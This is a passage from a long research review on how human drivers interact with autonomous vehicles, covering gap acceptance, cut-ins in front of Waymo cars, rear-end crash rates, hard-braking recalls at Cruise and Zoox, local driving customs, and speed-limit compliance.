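A Dutch field test found a clearer effect of making a vehicle recognisable as autonomous. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) report that drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of such a vehicle and merged closer in front of it after overtaking. The vehicle was an ordinary test car that the researchers could make look autonomous while a person drove it (the "Wizard of Oz" method). The 18 participants drove their own cars, which makes their choices more believable than those in a simulator, but the environment was controlled and they knew they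 were in an experiment.

Soni and colleagues also gave participants positive or negative information about how autonomous vehicles behave. After positive information, drivers merged even closer in front of the test car, according to Reddy's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, which includes this field test. A company that advertises how reliably its cars avoid crashes may therefore encourage other drivers to cut in front of them.

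### When people can see both the label and the movement

The effect of an autonomous vehicle's driving style on other drivers can also depend on whether they recognise it as autonomous. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers…*, had 95 people join a main road in a simulator. The autonomous vehicles drove either defensively or aggressively and were recognisable in only some scenarios. The researchers compared the gaps people accepted and their critical gap, roughly the shortest gap a driver will use.

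| Autonomous vehicles on the main road | When they drove defensively | When they drove aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | Shorter gaps | Longer gaps |
| Not recognisable | Longer gaps | Shorter gaps |

Each row of the table compares the two driving styles. Aggressive driving made people keep more distance when they could recognise the autonomous vehicles, but accept less distance when they couldn't.

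Reddy proposes that drivers imitate vehicles they take for ordinary cars, so aggressive traffic makes them more aggressive. When they know a computer is driving, their response depends on how much they trust it. Consistent with this, drivers kept longer gaps in front of aggressive vehicles they could recognise as autonomous, but not in front of the human drivers in the same traffic, so they seem to have judged each vehicle separately.

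Reddy put these gap choices into a traffic simulation in which 75% of vehicles were autonomous. With less defensive autonomous vehicles, accounting for people's changed behaviour increased the simulated delay for drivers on the side road by up to 75%.

Drivers may also imitate following distances. In a simulator study by Gouy and colleagues (2014), people drove beside a line of automated vehicles. They followed the car ahead more closely when the vehicles in the line were 0.3 seconds apart than when they were 1.4 seconds apart.

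But people can appear to drive differently when their habits haven't changed. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 drivers on a simulated motorway and raised the share of automated trucks from 20% to 80%. The drivers' distance behind each type of vehicle did not change. However, they kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every share, and the portion of their following time spent behind trucks rose from 8% to 48%. As a result, the portion spent less than 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle fell from 28.5% to 18.1%.

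Averages can also hide changes. Chen and colleagues found that differences between drivers explained 52% to 77% of the variation in their main results. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* reports another simulator experiment, in which more than 90% of participants changed their driving significantly among automated vehicles, but not all in the same way. If some people drive closer and others keep farther back, as Scarì and colleagues' participants did, the average may barely change while traffic becomes harder to predict.

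### Why a vehicle that always yields invites others to push in

Suppose a driver in a side road can either wait eight seconds for an approaching vehicle to pass or pull out now and make it brake. She considers a crash as bad as 100,000 seconds of delay. Pulling out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other vehicle fails to yield is below 8 in 100,000.

A driver waiting to pull out may put the chance that a human driver won't yield at one in 1,000, because that person could be looking at a phone or refuse to give way. Her expected loss from pulling out is 100 seconds and she would gain only eight, so she waits. If she believes an autonomous vehicle would fail to yield only once in a million times, her expected loss is a tenth of a second, so she pulls out. The driver behind her can reason the same way, so the autonomous vehicle may have to wait for a whole queue even though it has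 priority.

Millard-Ball (2018) made this argument about pedestrians. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises it in terms of game theory. If a vehicle always yields, taking the gap becomes a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other side does) for the people around it.

The argument holds only if the driver recognises the vehicle, trusts it to yield and cares only about her own time. TRL's participants often did not recognise the vehicle, and most of those who did still judged the gap as usual. Many drivers also dislike forcing anyone to brake, and a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi is in view of its cameras. The argument is therefore a better guide to how an impatient minority will drive than to how most people will.

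It also doesn't show that predictability itself is the problem. When a vehicle predictably keeps its priority, the driver in the side road is just as certain of what it will do, and she waits. The recognisable aggressive vehicles in Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah's experiment had roughly this effect.

Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether autonomous vehicles should vary their behaviour a little to discourage exploitation, without becoming worse at avoiding collisions. This would be hard, because if the vehicle still always brakes to prevent a crash, drivers can learn that and push in anyway. The variation would also make the vehicle less predictable to everyone who wasn't trying to exploit it.

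### Do drivers take advantage on real roads?

Alhuraish and colleagues studied how drivers behave outside experiments by searching 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars for cut-ins, in which a driver changes lanes just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 in front of a Waymo car and 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers.

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
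| Median gap when cutting in | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |

Drivers cutting in left a median gap two metres shorter in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human-driven ones. Most of the difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds, where the median gaps were 7.5 metres for Waymo's cars and 9.3 metres for human-driven ones. At 50 km/h these are time gaps of 0.54 and 0.67 seconds, so people leave very little room in front of each other too.

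Gaps below five metres were less common in front of Waymo's cars, although they should have been more common if drivers were exploiting those cars. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that Waymo's cars brake so reliably that the gap seldom stays that small. Such braking could explain why gaps grow after a cut-in, but the researchers measured the gaps as the other car entered the lane.

They also cite the speed of the cars cutting in as a sign that drivers expected Waymo's cars to make room. Cars cutting in front of a Waymo car were typically about 7 km/h faster than it, compared with 4 km/h for cut-ins in front of human drivers. But the gap behind a faster car grows after it cuts in, so a driver overtaking a slow Waymo car could reasonably move back in sooner without any thought of exploiting it.

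The paper's figures aren't entirely consistent either. For Waymo's cars, it reports a median smallest distance of 12.1 metres during a cut-in, which is larger than the median distance at the moment of entry. That is impossible if both distances are measured the same way over the same manoeuvre, as the paper's definitions imply. The difference in gaps may well be real, but these recordings are weak evidence about why it exists.

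Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that autonomous vehicles plan for at least two more metres of room when there is traffic in the next lane. That would protect against a sudden cut-in, but the extra room could also encourage another driver to cut in. A vehicle that keeps a two-second gap at 50 km/h stays about 28 metres behind the car in front. If someone cuts in 7.6 metres ahead, it has to drop back another 20 metres to restore the gap, which is then large enough for another car. In heavy traffic, the vehicle can fall back repeatedly this way, even if none of the drivers who cut in know or care that it is autonomous.

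Drivers also seem to follow autonomous vehicles closely on real roads. Wen and colleagues (2022) found in Waymo's recordings that drivers left shorter time gaps behind autonomous vehicles than behind human drivers, and drove more variably, according to Alhuraish and colleagues' summary of the study. Drivers may leave shorter gaps because they trust the vehicle, or because a smooth, slow lead car is easy to catch up with, as in Sharma and colleagues' simulator.

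Rahmani and colleagues think human drivers pushed Lyft's cars into giving way more often than Waymo's, which offers some support for the exploitation argument. Both companies' test cars were recognisable, so recognition alone doesn't explain the difference. People may have gone first because they saw a car hesitate, without any theory about how its software worked.

Experience with autonomous vehicles may matter more than these short experiments could show. A driver who commutes through a city full of robotaxis gets far more practice in one month than TRL's participants got in ten short drives. *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes research on cyclists who shared the road with a self-driving shuttle. Those who had encountered it before liked it more but were less inclined to give way to it. Drivers may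 not respond the same way, because a low-speed collision is less likely to injure them but their vehicles cost more to repair.

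## Does cautious driving cause collisions?

Cautious driving probably causes some rear-end collisions, but nobody has published data that show how many. Human drivers rear-ended early test vehicles unusually often, but they rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars less often than they rear-ended each other, according to Teoh and colleagues. Neither finding shows whether caution adds to these crashes. A car that never gets distracted could be rear-ended less often than a human driver and still be rear-ended more often than it would be if it drove less cautiously.

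### Early test vehicles

Since 2014, California has required companies to report every collision involving their test vehicles on public roads, however slight. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) analysed the reports up to March 2017. The most common crash was an ordinary car rear-ending a test vehicle, and in 60% of cases the vehicles' relative speed was below 16 km/h.

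*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) found that 73% of crashes in autonomous mode involved the automated vehicle being struck from behind. This share alone doesn't show that the vehicles' driving provoked those crashes, because it also depends on how many other crashes the vehicles have. If a company prevents half of its other crashes, the share of rear-end crashes rises even though other drivers hit its cars no more often.

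Goodall therefore divided the crashes by the miles the vehicles had driven in autonomous mode. For human drivers, Goodall used a naturalistic study that recorded more than 3,500 people in their own cars with cameras and sensors between 2012 and 2014. The study recruited many young and old drivers, so Goodall weighted the results to match the ages of American drivers.

| Vehicles | Struck-from-behind crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
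|---|---|---|
| All test vehicles | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Waymo, mostly in suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Cruise, mostly in central San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

Overall, other drivers hit the test vehicles from behind nearly five times as often as they hit human-driven cars. The test vehicles' total includes 18 crashes in which the safety driver had taken over just before the impact. Without those crashes, the test vehicles' rate falls to 14.5, still four times the rate for human-driven cars.

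Reporting rules can distort comparisons between autonomous vehicles' crashes and human drivers' crashes. People often don't call the police after a minor bump, so police records leave out some crashes, whereas a company testing autonomous vehicles has to report even a scratched bumper. Goodall criticises an earlier comparison by Schoettle and Sivak (2015) for comparing all of the test vehicles' crashes, including those without damage, with human crashes serious enough for a police report.

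The naturalistic study avoids most of this problem because it recorded minor crashes too. But its analysts found events through the cars' motion sensors or a button the driver pressed, so they may have missed some very gentle contacts that a company would have reported. Goodall tried to compare only crashes of similar severity but gave up because a trivial bump could count as serious if it broke an expensive sensor or someone's neck hurt the next day.

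Where the vehicles drove explains much more of the difference. A car often has another close behind it in stop-and-go city traffic, but rarely on an empty country road. Goodall reports in a poster on the study that Waymo's rate was only 1.4 times that of human drivers in business and industrial areas, and that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Goodall writes in the paper that Waymo's rate falls within the interval for those drivers, but the rate is slightly above that interval. A rough calculation from the crash counts puts the true ratio anywhere from just under 1 to almost 2, so Waymo's test cars may well have had these crashes at a higher rate than people did.

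Cruise's rate is much harder to interpret. It was more than six times the human rate for urban areas, but that human rate is based on only about five crashes. Goodall also notes that the areas the naturalistic study classed as urban seem less dense than central San Francisco.

### Stopped or still moving?

Goodall looked for a cause by separating crashes in which the test vehicle had stopped from those in which it was still moving. Only the stopped vehicles had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers in similar areas. Goodall concluded that if the vehicles' behaviour contributed to the crashes, the reason was more likely when and where they stopped than how sharply they slowed down.

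That conclusion combines two very different companies. Waymo's cars had already stopped in 37 of their 47 struck-from-behind crashes, but Cruise's had stopped in only 20 of 67. Applying these proportions to each company's overall rate gives approximate rates for the two situations:

| Crashes per million miles | Vehicle had stopped | Vehicle was moving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo test cars | 8.2 | 2.2 |
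| Cruise test cars | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |

Goodall's explanation fits Waymo, whose moving cars seem to have had fewer of these crashes than human drivers did, but not Cruise, whose cars were usually moving when other drivers hit them.

A car that is stationary on impact may have braked sharply a second earlier. In the two-car calculation for 50 km/h, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react hits a car that stopped about 0.3 seconds before. A crash report would describe that car as stopped, although the driver hit it because it had braked hard.

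*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 14 actual rear-end collisions and two that Waymo simulated to see what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. In all but one of the 16, the other vehicle hit the Waymo car. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo car had been travelling straight and had either stopped for a traffic light or sign or was slowing gradually for traffic. A human driver would normally have done the same, so these eight are poor examples of excessive caution.

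### Crash counts without mileage

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, collected a larger set of crashes. It included 1,099 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems, many from California's reports, and about 35,000 involving human-driven vehicles, from the state's traffic records. Human-driven vehicles hit automated ones from behind in 252 crashes, and automated vehicles hit human-driven ones from behind in 67.

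These counts include crashes in which a person was driving the automated vehicle. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that the computer was driving in 64% of the 252 cases, and a person in 72% of the 67. Converting the percentages back into crashes gives a clearer comparison:

| Who was driving the automated vehicle | Another vehicle hit it from behind | It hit another vehicle from behind |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | about 161 | about 19 |
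| A person | about 91 | about 48 |

The vehicle was hit more than eight times as often as it hit someone else when the computer was driving, and about twice as often when a person was driving. Some crashes in the second row may belong in the first, because Goodall found that in 31 of 88 crashes reported as manual driving, the computer had been in control until just before the crash.

The eight-to-one ratio would be good evidence of safe driving if the vehicle rarely hits anyone and other drivers hit it at the usual rate. But it could also indicate a serious problem, if the vehicle hits others as often as human drivers do and other drivers hit it eight times as often. The number of miles driven is needed to tell which is true, because it allows each type of crash to be counted per mile.

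Abdel-Aty and Ding also ran a matched comparison, which has the same limitation. They paired each of 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles that happened on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one within five miles. They also controlled for the day of the week and time of day. They then used a statistical model to estimate which features were more common in the automated vehicles' crashes.

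The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79), and the odds that the vehicle was turning were 1.99 times as high (1.42 to 2.78). Abdel-Aty and Ding describe this as a higher chance of crashing in those conditions, but they compared only vehicles that had crashed, which can't show how likely a crash was.

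Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes by day and 10 at dusk, and an autonomous fleet that covers the same distance at the same times has 10 by day and 5 at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk rather than by day are 0.1 for people and 0.5 for the fleet, which gives an odds ratio of 5. The ratio is high even though the fleet has half as many crashes at dusk as people do, because it has 90% fewer by day.

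The dawn and dusk result is also odd because, before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes (3.5%, including crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems) than of the human-driven vehicles' (4.9%). Matching by time of day should remove many of the differences in daylight, so the estimate may depend on relatively few crashes.

The turning result is more relevant to caution. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that automated vehicles are slow to start turning at intersections, which can lead human drivers to hit them from behind or from the side. This is plausible, but their model couldn't test it because it included no measure of hesitation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless operation by all American companies from 2021 to 2024. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across the other's path made up less than half as large a share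 of driverless vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The two studies define turning crashes differently, and neither measures how often they happen per mile.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo publishes its crashes and its mileage, which totalled 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar streets in the same parts of each city. The human benchmark excludes freeways and adds an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police.

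| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, with an injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Front-to-rear, with an airbag deployed | 57 | 34 | −41% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection, with an injury | 404 | 15 | −96% |

Waymo marks all three differences as statistically significant. If the benchmark is treated as exact, so that the only uncertainty is chance variation in Waymo's own count, the 95% interval for the reduction is 36% to 58% for front-to-rear injury crashes and 17% to 59% for those in which an airbag deployed.

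Waymo's figures also show why the share of rear-end crashes is misleading. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of injury crashes in the human benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's, even though Waymo has about half as many of them per mile. Their share is high because Waymo has prevented nearly all intersection crashes.

The published table doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo car hit someone from those in which someone hit it, and only the second kind can show whether the cars' caution surprises the drivers behind them. Jang provides a way to estimate the split. In rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human-driven vehicles the ratio is 1, since every ordinary rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

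If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, other drivers hit the Waymo car in about 79 and the Waymo car hit another vehicle in about 9. The comparable number of crashes in which human-driven cars were hit is about 85, half of the benchmark's 169. On this estimate, other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars about 7% less often than human-driven cars, but with so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter lower to a sixth higher. Nearly all of the 48% reduction may therefore come from Waymo's cars rarely rear-ending other vehicles.

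Waymo does better in the best outside analysis, by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They examined companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often.

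IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads passed this test. Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. The researchers compared them with crashes that human drivers had reported. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, so the method probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. But the 40% figure must be uncertain, because there were only 64 crashes of all kinds.

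The two results may differ because they include different injuries. Waymo includes every crash in which someone alleges an injury. The IIHS researchers treated a crash as unlikely to reach the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Rear-end crashes often cause neck pain that seems minor at the time, so Waymo's count could include many that the IIHS count leaves out. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes that can be matched to federal reports, so researchers could directly count how often its vehicles hit others and how often they were hit.

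On either estimate, the evidence doesn't support the claim that Waymo's current cars are rear-ended more often than human-driven cars. Caution may still cause some of these crashes. Texting and drunkenness don't impair Waymo's driving, so its cars should need to brake at the last moment less often, which alone should give the drivers behind them more time to react. Needless stops could offset part of this benefit without raising the rear-end crash rate above that of human drivers.

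Crash totals can also miss some of the harm. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo car that has stopped unexpectedly, but leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car brakes hard, the driver behind stops just in time, and a third driver hits the second, the collision wouldn't count even though it began with the Waymo car. Waymo has a fair reason for the rule, because police statistics also leave out untouched vehicles, but neither set of figures is suited to finding collisions that a car helps cause without being touched.

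Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking by comparing how often autonomous and human-driven vehicles had stopped before impact in rear-end crashes. The share was 52% for autonomous vehicles and 65% for human-driven ones. Jang takes this as a sign that the autonomous vehicles' driving style had not made others hit them more often. But a vehicle that brakes without warning may well still be moving when the car behind hits it, so the lower share doesn't rule out abrupt braking. The human figure also depends heavily on the data source, at 65% in Jang's police-reported crashes but about 18% in Goodall's naturalistic recordings.

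The difference was much larger in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, where 65% of autonomous vehicles and 6% of human-driven ones were stationary. This pattern would appear if autonomous vehicles stopped in their lane while other traffic kept moving, or if they detected another car drifting towards them and stopped before it hit them.

### Investigations into hard braking

Regulators have found clearer evidence of a problem in individual crashes. In December 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Cruise after reports of three crashes in which a Cruise car with a safety driver braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind. Each time, that road user then hit the back of the car. The crashes reportedly injured two people. Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 and changed their software, and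 NHTSA closed the investigation.

In May 2024 the regulator began a similar investigation into Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Two of its test vehicles, modified Toyota Highlanders, had braked suddenly, and a motorcyclist had run into the back of each. Both riders had minor injuries. In March 2025 Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to update the software that had caused unexpected hard braking.

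Cruise's crashes show how a response meant to be safe can help cause a collision. Slowing down usually reduces the danger from something ahead, but it gives someone approaching from behind less time to react. A planner that brakes whenever it predicts a collision, without considering where the other vehicle is, can make that collision more likely.

These cases involve sudden braking, which is only one form of caution, so they don't show that long following distances or early, gentle braking cause crashes. The software updates also don't show how common the problem was, because a regulator can require a remedy for a defect without first estimating how many crashes it causes per mile.

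### Legal fault and cause

A driver is legally at fault if she failed in a duty, such as keeping enough distance to stop. An action is a cause of a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. One crash can have several causes, and only one of the people involved may be legally at fault. A driver who follows too closely and hits a vehicle that braked for a plastic bag is probably at fault, but the needless braking was also a cause.

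Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 12 early crashes of test vehicles in California, all at low speed near intersections. The test vehicle was at fault in only one, in which it wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would give way. In most of the crashes where the other driver was at fault, they concluded that the driver had expected the test vehicle to behave differently. Twelve crash reports are a small sample and can't show directly what the drivers expected, but the pattern is what we would expect if unpredictable driving contributed to crashes blamed on other people.

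Fault statistics would miss cautious driving's contribution to a crash if the other driver was held responsible. Waymo doesn't publish fault for its crashes, because it considers that a legal question, but it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. These were third-party liability claims, which insurers pay when their customer is responsible. If a driver runs into the back of a Waymo car that braked for no good reason, that driver's insurer will usually pay, and the crash may not appear in Waymo's claims.

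The written reports can be misleading too, since each company writes its own. Jang had a language model read the reports and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the autonomous vehicle had hit the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these, although Jang had told it to ignore fault and consider only how the vehicles made contact. Jang attributes this discrepancy to how the companies describe events, and therefore based the estimate of 0.12 on the recorded points of contact. A researcher who relies on the descriptions to decide whether braking was reasonable would face a similar bias.

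### What would show that caution caused a crash?

To find out whether caution caused a particular crash, an investigator must work out what would have happened if the vehicle had driven less cautiously. Suppose a driver looking at her phone hits an autonomous vehicle that has stopped at a red light. Almost any driver would have stopped there, so the vehicle's caution made no difference. Now suppose she hits it as it slows for the parked van, where most drivers would have kept their speed. If the vehicle had kept its speed too, she would probably have followed it safely past the van, so her phone use and the vehicle's caution both caused the crash.

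The investigator would need the vehicle's speed and braking over the last several seconds, the distance and speed of the car behind, and what the software was braking for. Recordings of human drivers passing the same place would show whether they slow down there too. The investigator could then simulate the event with the human drivers' braking in place of the vehicle's, keep the following driver's reaction time the same, and check whether she still hits the vehicle.

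Federal crash data contain only part of the information needed to tell whether cautious driving causes collisions. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, describes an analysis of 1,493 crashes in which the automated system had been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, including those where it handed over control shortly before impact. The analysts also recorded whether the vehicle was stopped, turning or slowing, but the "slowing" label doesn't indicate how hard a vehicle braked or why. Espeland presents the results as descriptive statistics and makes no claims about safety.

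Crash reports also leave out the times a vehicle braked and wasn't hit, so they can't show how much braking raises the risk of a crash. If needless hard braking came before 10% of rear-end crashes, it would be a minor issue for a vehicle that spent 10% of its time braking that way, but a serious danger for one that did so once a month. Companies have the missing data because their vehicles log every trip.

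The strongest evidence would come from an experiment. A company could randomly assign each vehicle one of two software versions that differ only in how readily they brake, then compare how often other drivers rear-end each version. Injuries are too rare for this to work quickly. At the estimated rate of 79 in 271 million miles, each version would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles to give the company an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. Minor contacts are much more common, and if they still happened at the rate Goodall found for Waymo's test cars, about 43 million miles per version would be enough.

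The company would also have to count every other type of crash, because a version that brakes less readily might hit more pedestrians. Rear-end collisions are the most common type among human drivers, but they account for only about 5% of crash deaths, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. A driving policy that causes a few extra rear-end collisions could still be safer if it prevents even a small number of crashes with pedestrians.

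## Should an autonomous vehicle follow local driving customs?

An autonomous vehicle should follow local customs that are legal, and should break the law to follow a custom only where a regulator has approved the exception in advance. Many customs are legal, such as giving up priority to let a car out of a side road. The difficult cases are those where other drivers expect something illegal, such as rolling through a stop sign or keeping up with speeding traffic.

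### Four-way stops and double-parked trucks

Under California law, the first car to reach a four-way stop goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left gives way. By custom, a driver on a two-lane approach may set off with the car beside her, since that car is already holding up the cross traffic. The Wall Street Journal describes a Waymo car doing this in San Francisco instead of waiting its turn. Someone who didn't know the custom would think the car had gone out of turn. The custom would be of little use in Britain, where junctions like this usually have give-way lines or a roundabout.

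Waymo (2022) argued against fixed margins, such as always staying at least 40 centimetres from any object, because they don't work in dense cities. Suppose a double-parked truck leaves five metres of road free, and the autonomous vehicle and an oncoming car are each 2.1 metres wide. That leaves 80 centimetres to split between the gaps beside the truck, between the two vehicles and at the far kerb. Keeping 40 centimetres on each side of the autonomous vehicle would leave no gap between the oncoming car and the kerb, so the autonomous vehicle would have to wait until nobody was coming.

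Two human drivers might slow down and squeeze past each other with about 27 centimetres in each gap. An autonomous vehicle that waits instead holds up everyone behind it in a city where people drive this way, but one that squeezes through would alarm the oncoming driver in a town where drivers normally take turns.

### Courtesy at three roundabouts

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, tried to measure how such habits differ between countries. They selected pairs of cars from recordings of human drivers at two American roundabouts and one German one. In each pair, one car was entering the roundabout while the other was already in it.

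Their model assumes that a driver balances three aims. Egoism is her own progress, comfort and safety. Confidence is her wish to make the other car's response easy to predict. Courtesy means leaving the other driver's plans undisturbed, and the model scores it as

courtesy = e^(−D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the other car would probably do on an empty road and what it will probably do with her there. If she changes nothing for the other driver, D is zero and courtesy is 1. An algorithm then estimated from each car's movements which aim mattered most at each moment. The table gives the share of time for which each aim dominated among drivers entering the roundabout.

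| Roundabout | Sign at entrance | Pairs of cars | Egoism | Courtesy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stop | 168 | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| United States | Yield | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Germany | Yield | 26 | 35% | 14% | 51% |

The data from the two roundabouts with yield signs are too limited to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that driving preferences vary significantly between cultures. If each driver had only one dominant aim, the courtesy figures would amount to about eight of 25 Americans and four of 26 Germans, and a difference that large often arises by chance. The two American roundabouts also differ by 18 percentage points, slightly more than the two countries do. The researchers attribute that gap to the signs, but the shape of the road or the amount of traffic could have contributed to either difference.

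The label "courtesy" also needs careful interpretation. One driver counted as confident for entering quickly behind a circulating car, assuming it would keep its speed. That may show trust in the other driver more than bad manners.

A simulation in the same paper shows that a car can be courteous without always being cautious. When the courteous car was ahead, it sped up to get out of the other car's way, and it braked only when it was behind or level. It kept an average of 10.3 metres from the other car and the encounter took 4.4 seconds, compared with 8.7 metres and 4.6 seconds for a selfish car. But the simulation gave the other car the courteous car's exact plan, which no driver at a real roundabout has.

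### The Google car and the bus

A car that relies on a custom can crash if the other driver doesn't follow it. On 14 February 2016, a test car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, was preparing to turn right in Mountain View, California, with a safety driver on board. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the company's report on the crash. The car moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane to pass traffic waiting at a red light, then stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. When the light turned green, it let a few cars pass and began to move back towards the centre of the lane as a city bus approached from behind.

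The safety driver saw the bus in the mirror and expected it to slow down or stop. About three seconds later, the car touched the side of the bus. The car was moving at less than 3 km/h and the bus at about 24 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Google accepted some responsibility and thought the bus driver had expected the car to stay where it was.

If the bus held that speed, it was about 20 metres away when the safety driver saw it. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the bus driver would have had 10 metres left and could have stopped by braking at about 2.2 m/s². The bus driver could probably have made room, but Google was wrong to assume that this would happen. In a news report held by the AI Incident Database, a spokeswoman for the bus operator said that a bus carrying passengers doesn't stop instantly and that nobody should pull out in front of one.

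The car was in that position because it was following another custom. According to the same report, Google had recently changed the software so that the car would keep to the right before a right turn in a wide lane, since drivers get annoyed when a turning car holds them up. Human drivers who do this also know how to merge back into traffic and whom they can expect to let them in, but Google had not taught the car that part of the custom. It then changed the software again to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

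### Does obeying the speed limit add risk?

Some people argue that an autonomous vehicle should speed when everyone else does, because a slow car among fast ones is dangerous. The argument goes back to *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964), which used the accident records of nearly 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of American rural highway to compare their speeds with those of ordinary traffic. Drivers at about the average speed had the fewest accidents per mile. The rate was higher for both slower and faster drivers, forming a U-shaped curve, and was highest at very low speeds. In a third of two-car rear-end collisions, the cars' speeds had differed by at least 30 mph (48 km/h), compared with 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic.

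The further an autonomous vehicle's speed falls below that of the surrounding traffic, the more cars overtake it. A motorway carrying 1,000 cars an hour at 115 km/h has about 8.7 cars on each kilometre. In an hour, about 130 cars would overtake an autonomous vehicle that keeps to a limit of 100 km/h, but only 26 would overtake one travelling at 112 km/h. Hauer (1971) worked out this relationship and called for action against slow driving as well as fast driving.

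Lave (1985) made a similar argument from state death rates, finding that they were related to differences in drivers' speeds but not to average speed. A 1990s article in Access Magazine summarized this as "Variance kills, not speed."

Davis (2002) replied that it is a mistake to read an individual's risk from such statistics, which describe groups. In an invented example, a driver's risk depends only on her own speed and doubles with every extra 10 km/h. On one road everyone drives at 90 km/h, and each driver's risk is 1. On another, half drive at 80 and half at 100, so their risks are 0.5 and 2 and the average is 1.25. The average speed is the same on both roads, but the road with more variation has 25% more crashes. Yet its slow drivers have the lowest risk on either road, and one who sped up to 90 to fit in would double her risk.

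So Lave's kind of data can't show that driving slowly is dangerous. Solomon's data covers individual drivers and therefore can, but it has other faults. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) points out that police, drivers and witnesses supplied the speeds of the cars in accidents, and they may have been wrong. Many of the "slow" cars had probably slowed down to turn or had just joined the road, whereas Solomon measured the speeds of ordinary traffic away from junctions.

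West and Dunn (1971) used trained crash investigators and speed sensors in the road to study crashes on an Indiana highway. Turning vehicles accounted for 44% of the crashes. Among the other vehicles, crash risk barely changed within 15 mph (24 km/h) of the average speed. Vehicles slower or faster than that had about six times the average crash rate, though the study covered only 114 crashes.

The relationship between speed and crash risk is different again on city streets. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Kloeden and colleagues (1997) reconstructed the speeds of more than 150 cars in injury crashes on Australian roads with a 60 km/h limit. Risk was lowest for cars at or below the median speed, which was about the limit, and rose steeply above it.

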